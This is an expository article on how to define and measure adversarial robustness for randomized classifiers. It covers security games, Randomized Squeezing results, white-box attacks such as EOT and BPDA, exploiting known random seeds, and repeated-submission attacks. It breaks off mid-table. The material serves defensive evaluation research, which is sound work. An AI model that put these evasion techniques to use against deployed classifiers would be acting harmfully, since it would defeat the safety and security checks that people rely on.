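# Adversarial Examples for Randomized Classifiers: Why There Is No Fixed Set, and How to Measure Robustness Instead

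## Fixed sets of adversarial examples, and why a randomized classifier has none

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, an image classifier might label photographs "cat" or "truck", and a spam filter labels messages "spam" or "not spam". People who worked on spam filters had long known that senders adapt their messages to get through. Work by Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 made adversarial examples a research field of their own, because the altered images that fooled their classifiers could look unchanged to a person. Adversarial examples are a practical concern wherever security or safety depends on a classifier, as in malware detection, face recognition or self-driving cars.

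Some defences have the classifier make random choices each time it runs, so the attacker cannot know in advance exactly which computation will process the altered image. The same image may then get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next. The usual way of defining and counting adversarial examples assumes that a given image always gets the same label.

### The standard definition

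Take an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Choose a distance $d$ between inputs and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change that the attacker may make under that distance. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, give the definition in its usual form: $x'$ is an adversarial example for a classifier $h$ if $d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$, the correct label of $x'$ is still $y$, and $h(x') \ne y$. The condition on the correct label rules out cheating, since repainting a cat as a dog fools nobody. In practice researchers pick $\varepsilon$ so small that they take this condition for granted. What remains is a set:

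$$S_\varepsilon(x,y) = \{\,x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ h(x') \ne y\,\}$$

Common distances are the number of changed pixels ($\ell_0$), the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) and the largest change to any single pixel value ($\ell_\infty$). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a standard budget is 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by up to 8.

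Because $h$ always returns the same label for the same input, one run is enough to tell whether $x'$ belongs to the set. A researcher can save $x'$ to a file and send it to a colleague, who will get the same wrong label from the same model.

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still labelled correctly under attack, follows directly. It is the share of test inputs whose set is empty. (An input that the classifier mislabels without any help counts as a failure, since $x$ then belongs to its own set.)

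This definition is very much in use. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built a new evaluation method on it in July 2026. For each test input they search for $\delta^\star(x)$, the smallest perturbation that makes the model err, and they define robust accuracy as a function of the budget over a test set $D$:

$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta^\star(x)\| > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

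The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the same count of empty sets, because $S_\varepsilon(x,y)$ is empty exactly when even the smallest fooling change exceeds the budget. Scionis and colleagues object that existing benchmarks report only one point on the curve, and their own figures show how much the result depends on the choice. One CIFAR-10 model in their pool has a robust accuracy of 67.8% at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget but only 10.4% at the standard budget under $\ell_1$, which adds up the changes to all pixels. Measured robust accuracy can overstate the true value but not understate it, because finding a fooling input proves that the set has a member, while failing to find one doesn't prove that the set is empty.

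The formula does not account for randomness. Each input has one $\delta^\star$, and each term in the sum is 0 or 1.

How hard it is to find a member of the set depends on what the attacker knows. Sharad and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the system, including the neural network's weights and any defence, from a black-box attacker, who knows only what is public. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, most often the original model but not the defence around it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also uses the attacker's knowledge as one axis of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. For a deterministic classifier, the attacker's knowledge doesn't change which inputs are in the set, though a black-box attacker may need thousands of queries to find one that a white-box attacker computes from the model's gradients.

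### Draws and the error probability

A randomized classifier makes fresh random choices on each run, and its label for an input depends on those choices. We write it as $C(x; r)$, where the draw $r$ is one outcome of all the choices. For a fixed $r$, $C(\cdot\,; r)$ is a deterministic classifier. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) similarly indexes a randomized defence by its random seed. Randomness in training does not make a classifier randomized, since a network that is trained from random starting weights and then frozen is deterministic.

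A classifier can make random choices at almost any stage. Sharad and colleagues add an independent random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to every pixel, then pass the image through a denoising filter. Guo and colleagues, whose defence they test for comparison, take 30 random crops of the image, rescale them and average the network's predictions. Other designs randomly resize or pad the image, or disturb the network's weights. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies mixtures, which are classifiers that hold several complete models and pick one at random for each input. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents an image classifier with two forms of randomness inside the network. A language model that samples its answer word by word is also a randomized classifier once someone sorts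 its answers into labels such as "complied" and "refused".

For any of these, the quantity to look at is the error probability, the probability over draws that the classifier mislabels the input:

$$p(x') = \Pr_r\big[\,C(x'; r) \ne y\,\big]$$

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomized classifier as a map from inputs to probability distributions over labels. The paper's loss for a single input is this $p$. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which one label has probability 1, so $p$ is 0 or 1 for every input.

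Success probabilities between 0 and 1 are common in practice. Sharad and colleagues took 100 attack images for each of their attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits and ran the classifier 200 times at each noise level. Without noise, each image either always fooled the classifier or never did. With strong noise ($\delta = 0.5$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), many of the images had success probabilities spread between 0 and 1.

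The definition of $p$ assumes that the attacker must choose $x'$ without knowing $r$. A white-box attacker knows the exact probabilities with which the classifier draws $r$, but need not know which value it will draw next. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, require a mixture to choose its model independently of the input and call this assumption crucial, because otherwise an attacker could interfere with the choice. For a similar reason, Sharad and colleagues ask for noise from a cryptographic generator with an unpredictable key.

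### Union, intersection and threshold

Each draw has its own set of adversarial examples, by the standard definition applied to $C(\cdot\,; r)$:

$$S_r = \{\,x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ C(x'; r) \ne y\,\}$$

Defining a single set for $C$ as a whole is harder. We could use the union of the $S_r$, which contains every permitted input that fools the classifier on at least one draw, or their intersection, which contains the inputs that fool it on every draw. We could also choose a threshold $t$ and keep the inputs with $p(x') \ge t$.

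For example, a mixture might pick model A with probability 0.4 and models B and C with probability 0.3 each. All three label the unaltered $x$ correctly, and only three altered inputs within the perturbation budget fool any of them. Input $u$ fools only A, $v$ fools B and C, and $w$ fools only C.

| Altered input | Models it fools | Error probability | In the union | In the intersection | In the set at t = 0.5 |
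|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | A | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| v | B, C | 0.6 | yes | no | yes |
| w | C | 0.3 | yes | no | no |

The union is $\{u, v, w\}$, and the intersection is empty. The set is $\{v\}$ at $t = 0.5$, $\{u, v\}$ at $t = 0.35$, and empty at $t = 0.7$. The intersection is empty because no single input works against all three models, but every draw is still vulnerable. Model A has the adversarial example $u$, B has $v$, and C has both $v$ and $w$.

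Robust accuracy therefore depends on which definition is used. On a test set containing only inputs like this one, it is 0% by the union or by a threshold of 0.5, and 100% by the intersection or by a threshold of 0.7. Papers still report a single percentage for randomized classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its randomized defence, under an attack that averages over several draws, and warns that attacks which ignore the randomness make such defences look better than they are. Readers can interpret such a figure only if they know the rule for counting images that fail on some draws and pass on others.

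Sharad and colleagues conclude that, for randomized classifiers, it is "no longer meaningful to talk about a set of adversarial examples", and they score attacks in a security game instead. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, since the union, the intersection and the threshold sets are all well defined, but there is no longer any reason to call one of them *the* set of adversarial examples.

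The union and the intersection are poor choices for a fixed set of adversarial examples. For a mixture, they are the cut-offs $p(x') > 0$ and $p(x') = 1$ on the error probability, and for some classifiers these cut-offs carry no information. One such classifier, which Pinot and colleagues analyse in their 2021 paper, adds Gaussian noise to the image and then applies an ordinary model $h$. The noise can move an image anywhere in the input space, though sometimes with only a minute probability. So if $h$ gives the correct label on some region of that space and a wrong label on another, every permitted $x'$ has an error probability strictly between 0 and 1. The union then contains everything within the budget, including the unmodified $x$, and the intersection is empty. Robust accuracy is therefore 0% by the union and 100% by the intersection, however good the classifier is and whatever the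 budget.

The union can also grow when a defence reduces the average number of successful attacks. The 2020 paper by Pinot and colleagues contains a toy example in which an attacker can flip the label of eight points near a straight decision boundary. On each run, the defender then tosses a fair coin to choose between the original classifier and a second one that resists those attacks. Six of the eight attacks now work only half the time, but three more points can also be attacked half the time. The union grows from eight vulnerable points to eleven, which makes the defence look harmful, even though the average number of successful attacks drops from 8 to 6.5 (two certain successes, plus half of nine).

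Someone still has to choose the threshold $t$. A value of 0.5 is appealing because inputs above it are misclassified more often than not, but an operator whose system makes a single irreversible decision might reasonably worry about an error probability of 0.01. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only a nonzero $p$. Any threshold also hides differences in $p$. At $t = 0.5$, for example, the set treats inputs with error probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike but excludes an input at 0.49.

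One run also no longer determines whether an input belongs to the set. An input with an error probability of 0.48 lies outside the set at $t = 0.5$, but 200 independent runs will produce at least 100 errors about 30% of the time, so two careful laboratories testing the same classifier could easily compile different lists.

### Errors on unaltered inputs

A randomized classifier also errs on unmodified inputs, because noise strong enough to disturb an attack also disturbs the underlying image. In the experiments of Sharad and colleagues, accuracy on natural images fell slightly at moderate noise levels. As the noise grew, accuracy on the ten-class datasets fell towards 10%, the level expected from guessing. Many natural inputs therefore have $p(x) > 0$, so $p(x')$ is informative about an attack only when compared with $p(x)$. If $p(x)$ is 0.05 and $p(x')$ is 0.06, the attacker has achieved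 almost nothing, although one unlucky run could put either $x'$ or $x$ on a list of adversarial examples.

Dbouk and Shanbhag define a perturbation as adversarial for a mixture if it makes the expected accuracy strictly lower than it is on the unaltered input, or equivalently if $p(x') > p(x)$. In the three-model example, this gives the same set as the union, because $p(x) = 0$ there. For a classifier with Gaussian noise, the two sets can differ, since $p$ varies smoothly from one image to the next and some permitted changes lower it. But nearly every natural image will have some neighbour with a slightly higher error probability, so if robustness meant having no adversarial perturbation in this sense, nearly every image would fail because of increases too small to matter. The definition doesn't account for how much a perturbation raises the error probability, so Dbouk and Shanbhag have their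 attacker look for the permitted input with the lowest expected accuracy, which is $v$ in the example, instead of stopping at the first input that qualifies.

The comparison with the baseline is also not enough on its own. A classifier that ignores the image and picks one of ten labels at random has an error probability of 0.9 on every image. No perturbation raises that probability, so the classifier has no adversarial perturbations under Dbouk and Shanbhag's definition. The 2021 paper by Pinot and colleagues describes the same limiting case, in which the classifier becomes very robust and completely inaccurate as its output approaches a uniform guess over the labels.

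## A security game that scores attacks instead of listing examples

Sharad, Marson, Truong and Karame, of NEC Laboratories, first circulated their paper in December 2018 and published it at the security conference ASIA CCS in 2020. A randomized classifier has no single set of adversarial examples to count, so they count how often an attacker wins when the classifier makes fresh random choices for every attack image. They use a security game, a standard tool of cryptography in which an attacker interacts with the system only through fixed procedures called oracles, and the rules state exactly what counts as a win.

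### The rules of the game

The game takes four inputs: a classifier $C$, an attacker $A$, a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and a number $N$ of submissions. It runs as follows.

1. A counter $n$ starts at 0.
2. The attacker can send inputs to the Classify oracle, which runs $C$ with a fresh draw and returns the label.
3. The attacker submits a pair $(x, x')$ to the Attack oracle, where $x$ is a starting image and $x'$ an altered version of it. The pair is valid only if $d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$ and the attacker has not already made a submission for the same $x$.
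4. The Attack oracle runs $C$ on both images. If $C(x') \ne C(x)$, it adds 1 to $n$.
5. After $N$ submissions the game outputs $n/N$, the attacker's success rate, written $\mathrm{succ}_{A,\varepsilon,N}(C)$.

The attacker can submit only one image per starting image, so near-copies can't raise the score. Sharad and colleagues point out that changing a few pixels of a successful attack image usually produces another successful image, and the attacker shouldn't get credit for both.

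The attacker has to commit to $x'$ before the Attack oracle makes its draw. By querying the Classify oracle, the attacker can estimate how often $x'$ works, but can't tell whether it will work on the Attack oracle's draw. The game records only the outcome of that draw, so nobody has to decide whether $x'$ "is" an adversarial example.

This makes $n/N$ a random variable. If submission $i$ succeeds with probability $s_i$, and the draws are independent, then

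$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{n}{N}\Big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big[\frac{n}{N}\Big] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(1-s_i).$$

Suppose an attacker submits 100 images that each succeed with probability 0.3. The expected score is 0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.046, so one game might well end at 0.25 and the next at 0.35. An attacker who submits 30 images that always succeed and 70 that never do would score exactly 0.30 every time.

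A deterministic classifier always behaves like that second case. Every $s_i$ is 0 or 1, so the variance is zero, and anyone with a copy of the classifier can compute the Attack oracle's outputs in advance. The attacker could just submit all $N$ images at once and have the successes counted. The usual success rate is therefore a special case of the game's output, and Sharad and colleagues introduce the Attack oracle only because this shortcut fails for randomized classifiers.

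### When a defence counts as effective

Write $C^d$ for the classifier $C$ with a defence $d$ added. Sharad and colleagues call $d$ effective against an attack $A$ if at least one of two conditions holds:

$$\mathrm{succ}_{A,\varepsilon,N}(C^d) \ll \mathrm{succ}_{A,\varepsilon,N}(C)$$

$$\mathrm{succ}_{A,\varepsilon^d,N}(C^d) = \mathrm{succ}_{A,\varepsilon,N}(C) \quad \text{for some } \varepsilon^d \gg \varepsilon$$

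Either the attack succeeds much less often at the same budget, or it needs a much larger budget to succeed as often as before. For a randomized classifier, both conditions must refer to expected success rates, because two random scores will rarely be exactly equal.

The definition doesn't quantify "much". Effectiveness is also relative to one attack, so a defence that is effective against an attacker who doesn't know about it can be useless against one who does.

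### Randomized Squeezing against attackers who do not know of it

Sharad and colleagues built their defence, Randomized Squeezing, on *Feature Squeezing*, an older deterministic defence by Xu, Evans and Qi (2017). It passes images through simple filters that remove fine detail, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to a coarser scale (5 bits leave 32 levels instead of 256). Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and non-local means averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

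Randomized Squeezing adds noise of at most $\delta$ in either direction before applying the filter. It clips values outside the permitted range of 0 to 1, because wrapping them around would destroy more of the image. It needs no retraining and calls the network once per image.

For the grey-box tests, Sharad and colleagues reused Xu and colleagues' attack images, 100 per attack. There were eleven attacks, counting a method twice if it was run with two choices of target label. CIFAR-10 has results for all eleven. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has results for ten because Xu and colleagues found that one attack made the digits unrecognizable. ImageNet, a set of photographs, has results for nine because another attack needed more memory than their machine had. Each accuracy figure with noise is an average over 200 runs.

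The table gives their ImageNet results at $\delta = 0.1$. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, first without noise and then with it. The third column shows accuracy against whichever single attack reduced it most.

| Filter | Average over nine attacks | Most damaging attack | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 → 67.82 | 0 → 34.70 | 69.70 → 64.00 |
| 5-bit depth | 30.56 → 67.97 | 0 → 34.86 | 69.40 → 63.00 |
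| 4-bit depth | 52.11 → 67.88 | 4 → 35.63 | 68.00 → 61.00 |
| 2×2 median | 68.11 → 66.46 | 22 → 53.44 | 65.40 → 57.00 |
| 3×3 median | 67.22 → 62.00 | 33 → 52.23 | 62.10 → 52.50 |
| Non-local means | 57.11 → 68.71 | 10 → 32.53 | 65.40 → 64.50 |

Adding noise to 5-bit squeezing more than doubled the average accuracy under attack, to 67.97%. Noise with no filter reached 67.82%, a difference of one or two images in 900, so the bit-depth filter added almost nothing to the noise.

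Randomness wasn't necessary for a good average either. The deterministic 2×2 median filter averaged 68.11% accuracy by itself, and adding noise made it slightly worse. But the average is a little misleading, because noise lowered the filter's accuracy against seven of the nine attacks and raised it sharply against FGSM and BIM, the two that had hurt it most. An attacker who could pick the strongest of the nine would have cut accuracy to 22% without noise and to 53.44% with it. Effectiveness is defined separately for each attack, so adding noise to the median filter is effective against FGSM and BIM and counterproductive against the other seven.

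Accuracy under attack (67.97%) is higher than accuracy on unaltered images (63.00%) because the two figures were measured on different images. Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the undefended model labelled correctly, whereas the unaltered images include some that it gets wrong. The undefended model labels 68.36% of ImageNet images correctly, so a rough estimate of robust accuracy over all images is 68% of 68%, or about 46%.

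The loss of accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images is also less certain than the table suggests. The figures without noise come from Xu and colleagues, while Sharad and colleagues used only 200 unaltered images to limit computation. The two figures can't come from the same 200 images, because 69.40% of 200 isn't a whole number. With 200 images, the standard error at 63% accuracy is about 3.4 percentage points, so the apparent loss of 6.4 points could be anything from almost nothing to 13.

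The tests on the other datasets used 10,000 unaltered images, and the gains were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, noise at $\delta = 0.05$ raised the accuracy of 5-bit squeezing under attack from 20.55% to 49.19%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.55% to 85.03%. The tradeoff was better for non-local means, whose accuracy under attack rose from 53.00% to 60.58% while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 0.28 points. On MNIST, noise slightly lowered the average accuracy under attack for two of the three filters.

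None of these attackers knew about the defence. They had computed their images against the bare network, and almost any disturbance can undo such finely tuned attacks. Xu and colleagues advised against using a single filter as a defence, and proposed detecting attacks by comparing the network's outputs with and without filtering. They noted that an attacker who knows a filter rounds every pixel to black or white can set pixels to 0.49 or 0.51, so that what looks like a grey square becomes any black-and-white picture after filtering. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same filter on MNIST, knowing how it worked. They fooled the classifier on every image, though the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 3.86.

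### How noise spreads out the success probabilities

Sharad and colleagues show the spread of success probabilities on MNIST in a heat map for 3×3 median smoothing. Each row is an attack, each column is one of its 100 images, and the shade of a cell is the estimated probability that the image fools the classifier. The map has only two shades without noise and many at $\delta = 0.5$. Each row's probabilities sum to the expected number of successes when the attacker submits each image once.

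The noise changed the average much less than it changed the individual cells. At the noise level chosen for this filter, accuracy under attack was 56.83%, compared with 55.30% without noise. An attacker who submits each image once therefore does about as well with the noise as without it.

An image that fails on all 200 runs may still succeed with a probability of up to about 1.5%, so a cell shaded as 0 doesn't prove that the image is harmless.

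### Attackers who know the defence

For the white-box tests, Sharad and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet images and gave each a random target label that the attack had to make the classifier output. They used two methods by Athalye and colleagues. Expectation over transformation (EOT), covered in a later section, follows gradients averaged over many random draws. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding, with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

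Sharad and colleagues attacked three randomized defences: Guo and colleagues' random cropping and rescaling, Cao and Gong's Region-Based Classification, and Randomized Squeezing with bit-depth reduction. Region-Based Classification normally takes a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies of an image, but they classified a single noisy copy, arguing that averaging over 100 images would give the same result.

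No defence held. The confidence that the classifier gave to the attacker's target label started near 0 and approached 1 in every case, but the attacks needed more steps when there was noise. Without randomness, fewer than 20 iterations brought the average confidence to 0.8. To reach even 0.6, the attacks needed about these many iterations:

| Defence | Iterations to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling, depending on crop size | 20, 35 or 50 |
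| Region-Based Classification, δ = 0.1 | 35 |
| Region-Based Classification, δ = 0.2 | 100 |
| Randomized Squeezing, δ = 0.1 | 45 |
| Randomized Squeezing, δ = 0.2 | 140 |

The attacker also had to change the images more when the defence was randomized. A normalized $\ell_2$ distortion below 0.02 was enough for high confidence against deterministic defences, while attacks on Region-Based Classification and Randomized Squeezing needed more than 0.025 at $\delta = 0.1$ and more than 0.035 at $\delta = 0.2$.

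Sharad and colleagues conclude that randomness makes the attacker's task "moderately harder", which might be enough where the attacker has little time or can make only small changes. That seems fair, if perhaps slightly generous. The figure of 140 iterations comes from using twice the noise they recommend for ImageNet, and at the recommended level the figure is 45. Extra iterations also do little to stop an attacker who has plenty of time to prepare images. Some of the attacks that Xu and colleagues ran on ImageNet already took more than ten minutes per image on a 2017 desktop computer. The second condition in the definition requires the defence to force a much larger budget on the attacker, and it is hard to say whether less than a doubling counts as "much larger".

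### Two rules that need repair

The objections and repairs that follow are analysis, and are not findings of Sharad and colleagues.

The limit of one submission per starting image makes sense for a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same result for the same image, but a randomized classifier can give a different result on each try. Suppose an altered image has an error probability of 0.1. The game gives it an expected score of about 0.1, but an attacker who sends it 20 times will get at least one error with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Anyone who can retry an upload or a login can do this, and the game's score doesn't account for it.

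If the average success rate in the MNIST heat map is about 43% and many images have success probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, then more than 43% of the images must have some chance of fooling the classifier. Each of those images will eventually fool it if the attacker keeps submitting it. Noise that barely changes the one-submission score can therefore help an attacker who resubmits.

The repair is to allow up to $k$ submissions per starting image while still counting each starting image at most once. This keeps the attacker from padding the score with near-copies. If the attacker sends the same $x'$ each time, and success means a wrong label, the expected score for that image becomes

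$$1 - \big(1 - p(x')\big)^k.$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives the original limit. For a deterministic classifier, the formula gives 0 or 1 for every $k$. The evaluator has to choose $k$ to match the system, such as $k = 3$ for a door that locks after three failures. The evaluator also has to apply the formula to the unaltered image with the same $k$, because an image with an error probability of 0.05 will produce at least one error in 20 runs 64% of the time without any attack.

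The condition $C(x') \ne C(x)$ causes a different problem because it compares two runs with separate random draws, which can disagree even when the images are identical. If the classifier gives $x$ the right label with probability 0.9 and one particular wrong label with probability 0.1, an attacker who submits $x$ unchanged succeeds with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. Forbidding $x' = x$ wouldn't help, because the attacker could change one pixel by a negligible amount.

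The condition can also hide a successful attack. Suppose a classifier with two labels gets $x$ right exactly half the time. The two runs disagree with probability 0.5 whatever $x'$ the attacker submits, so an attack that makes the classifier wrong every time gets the same score as doing nothing. A classifier that labels every image "cat" scores 0, so it looks perfectly robust.

Comparing the label of $x'$ with the correct label $y$ removes all three faults. The success probability is then the error probability $p(x')$, and the evaluator can report $p(x)$ next to it to separate the attack's effect from ordinary errors. Sharad and colleagues use the correct label in their experiments, where the heat map counts predictions that differ from it, so the flaw in the rule doesn't affect their measured results.

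Sometimes the correct label isn't available, or the question is only whether small changes make the classifier behave differently. In that case the evaluator can compare the whole distribution of labels for $x$ with the distribution for $x'$. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, define a risk of this kind. Write $M(x)$ for the distribution of labels that the classifier gives to $x$. Their risk is the share of inputs for which some permitted change moves that distribution by more than a chosen threshold $\eta$:

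$$\Pr_x\big[\,\exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ D(M(x'), M(x)) > \eta\,\big]$$

For $D$ they consider the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of labels. It is also the lowest probability that the two random outputs disagree, over all ways of pairing them. Drawing the outputs separately is one way to pair them, but it usually makes them disagree more often than necessary. For an unaltered image, the best pairing always matches each label with itself, so the distance is 0.

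Suppose an attack changes the probabilities in the example from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. Two separate draws then disagree with probability 0.5, compared with 0.18 without the attack. The total variation distance is 0.4, equal to the increase in error probability.

This repair again requires someone to choose a threshold, $\eta$, and it counts a change that makes the classifier more accurate just as much as one that makes it less accurate. Pinot and colleagues also consider total variation hard to compute, so they bound it using the Rényi divergence, which is easier to compute. When there are only a few labels, though, an evaluator can estimate total variation for a given pair of images by running the classifier many times on each. For a security test with known correct labels, scoring against $y$ is simpler and closer to what the defender cares about.

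## Measures of attack success for a random output

When an evaluator scores submissions against the correct label, an altered image succeeds with probability $p(x')$. An attacker's best success rate on a given test input also depends on whether the attacker knows the random draw, how many attempts the system allows, and whether the system acts on one output or on a vote over several outputs. The same classifier can look strong or weak depending on which of these conditions the evaluator assumes.

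### Attacks before the draw

Suppose a white-box attacker must submit an altered input before the draw. The attacker's best option is the permitted input with the highest error probability:

$$V_{\text{before}}(x,y) = \max_{x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} p(x')$$

This fits a server that makes fresh, unpredictable choices for every query and acts on the first output, such as a filter that checks each uploaded image once.

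Averaging $V_{\text{before}}$ over the test inputs gives the adversarial risk, the expected error when an attacker replaces each input with the worst permitted altered version. For a deterministic classifier, this is one minus the usual robust accuracy. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) starts from the adversarial risk of a single classifier and extends it to a probability distribution over classifiers. The 2021 paper by Pinot and colleagues uses the same quantity.

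### Attacks after the draw

An attacker who learns $r$ before choosing $x'$ faces an ordinary deterministic classifier, and needs only an input that fools that one draw. The measure is the probability that the draw has any adversarial example at all:

$$V_{\text{after}}(x,y) = \Pr_r\big[\,\exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ C(x'; r) \ne y\,\big]$$

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) defines such a measure for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Sampling the weights produces an ordinary network, which a verification program can check for adversarial examples. The measure is the probability that a sampled network fails this check, estimated by the share of samples that fail.

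Their version for class labels compares the label of $x'$ with a sampled label for the original image. As Cardelli and colleagues point out, the network is then likely to count as unsafe wherever it is unsure of the class. The rule $C(x') \ne C(x)$ in the security game has the same fault.

$V_{\text{after}}$ fits a manufacturer who samples one network and installs it permanently. An attacker who gets a copy can study that network at leisure.

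$V_{\text{before}}$ never exceeds $V_{\text{after}}$. Whenever a permitted $x'$ fools a draw, an attacker who knows that draw can also succeed by submitting the same $x'$. So $p(x') \le V_{\text{after}}$ for every permitted $x'$, including the best one.

The two measures differ in the earlier three-model mixture, in which $u$ fools A, $v$ fools B and C, and $w$ fools only C. An attacker who must choose an input before the model is drawn should submit $v$, which succeeds with probability 0.6. An attacker who knows which model was drawn can submit $u$ against A and $v$ against B or C, and succeeds every time.

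There is also a limit to the gap. If a mixture has $M$ models, then

$$\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{M} \;\le\; V_{\text{before}} \;\le\; V_{\text{after}}.$$

The vulnerable models have a total probability of $V_{\text{after}}$, so at least one has a probability of $V_{\text{after}}/M$ or more, and the attacker can target that one. Hiding the choice between two models therefore cuts the attacker's success probability by at most half.

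### Who could know the draw

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured how much knowing the random draw helps an attacker against a real defence. Diffusion-based purification adds Gaussian noise to an image, uses a denoising model to remove it in many small steps, and passes the result to a classifier. In the version they tested, each denoising step also adds fresh noise. They gave the attacker different parts of this noise in advance, using CIFAR-10 images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

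| Noise that the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Only the noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Only the noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

The gap between the first and last rows is about 30 percentage points, but not all of it comes from the order of moves. An attacker who doesn't know the noise has to average over many possible values, which makes the search harder. When Liu and colleagues ran a longer attack with more samples per step, robust accuracy with unknown noise fell from 47.27% to 41.02%, so at least six points of the gap came from searching too little.

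Another of their experiments suggests that much of the remaining gap is real. They made a single perturbation against 128 known noise settings by averaging the attack direction over all of them. It raised the classifier's loss much less than a perturbation made for one known setting. Each perturbation took only one gradient step, though, so a longer search might find one that works better across all 128.

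Liu and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to know the draw if the attacker knows the seed or initial state of the pseudo-random number generator. That could happen if a developer leaves a default seed in place or uses a predictable generator. It could also happen if the classifier runs on the attacker's own device, where the attacker can read or replace the random numbers. A remote attacker facing a server with a sound cryptographic generator has no such access, so $V_{\text{before}}$ is the appropriate measure for that attacker.

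### Thresholds and votes

An operator may only care whether an attack can push the error probability past some tolerable level $t$. The measure for one test input is then 1 if $V_{\text{before}} \ge t$ and 0 otherwise, and its average is the share of inputs that the attacker can push that far. The choice of $t$ is as arbitrary here as it was for threshold sets, but the adversarial risk does limit the result:

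$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[V_{\text{before}}(x,y) \ge t\big] \;\le\; \frac{\text{adversarial risk}}{t}$$

With an adversarial risk of 0.05, for instance, an attacker can reach an error probability of 0.5 on at most 10% of inputs.

A threshold arises naturally when the system runs the classifier many times and acts on the most common label. In the limit of infinitely many runs, the attack succeeds if some permitted $x'$ makes a wrong label more probable than $y$:

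$$\exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \max_{c \ne y} \Pr_r[C(x';r) = c] > \Pr_r[C(x';r) = y]$$

With two labels, this means $p(x') > 0.5$. With more labels, $p(x')$ can exceed 0.5 while the vote stays correct, for example if the correct label has probability 0.4 and three wrong labels have 0.2 each.

A vote over a limited number of fresh runs is still random. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes that randomness by drawing the random choices for all the runs once, in advance, and reusing them for every input.

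Evaluators have to know whether a defence takes its label from a single run or from a vote over many runs, because measured robustness can be much higher for the vote. Liu and colleagues point out that diffusion-based purification uses a single run, while randomized smoothing, which also adds noise, runs the classifier repeatedly to estimate the most probable label.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these cases with two measures. The first is the probability that a sampled network is safe on every permitted input, the counterpart of $1 - V_{\text{after}}$. The second, decision robustness, is whether the decision stays safe when the class probabilities are averaged over all networks. This averaging is close to a vote, except that more confident networks count for more.

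In one of their examples, the task is to tell speed limit signs from warning signs. They prove that the averaged probability of the correct class is at least 0.81 for every image within 2/255 of a certain 50 km/h sign, so no permitted change can flip the averaged decision. A single sampled network could still get such an image wrong. An average of 0.81 is compatible with 38% of the networks giving the correct class a probability just under 0.5 and the rest being certain of it. The share of networks with some adversarial example could be even higher, since different networks may fail on different images.

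### Repeated attempts

If the system makes a fresh draw for each submission, the resubmission formula from the repaired security game gives the probability of success within $N$ attempts, written ASR@N:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \big(1 - p(x')\big)^N.$$

This measure fits a system where an attacker needs only one success and loses little by failing. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tests such attackers in experiments described in a later section. If the classifier draws fresh randomness for each submission, the attacker's best plan is to find the input with the highest error probability and keep sending it. Switching between inputs doesn't help, because every submission fails with probability at least $1 - V_{\text{before}}$, whatever happened on earlier ones.

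The table scores the inputs of the three-model example, assuming that there are only two labels.

| Altered input | Success in one run | Success against a vote over 101 runs | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.994 |
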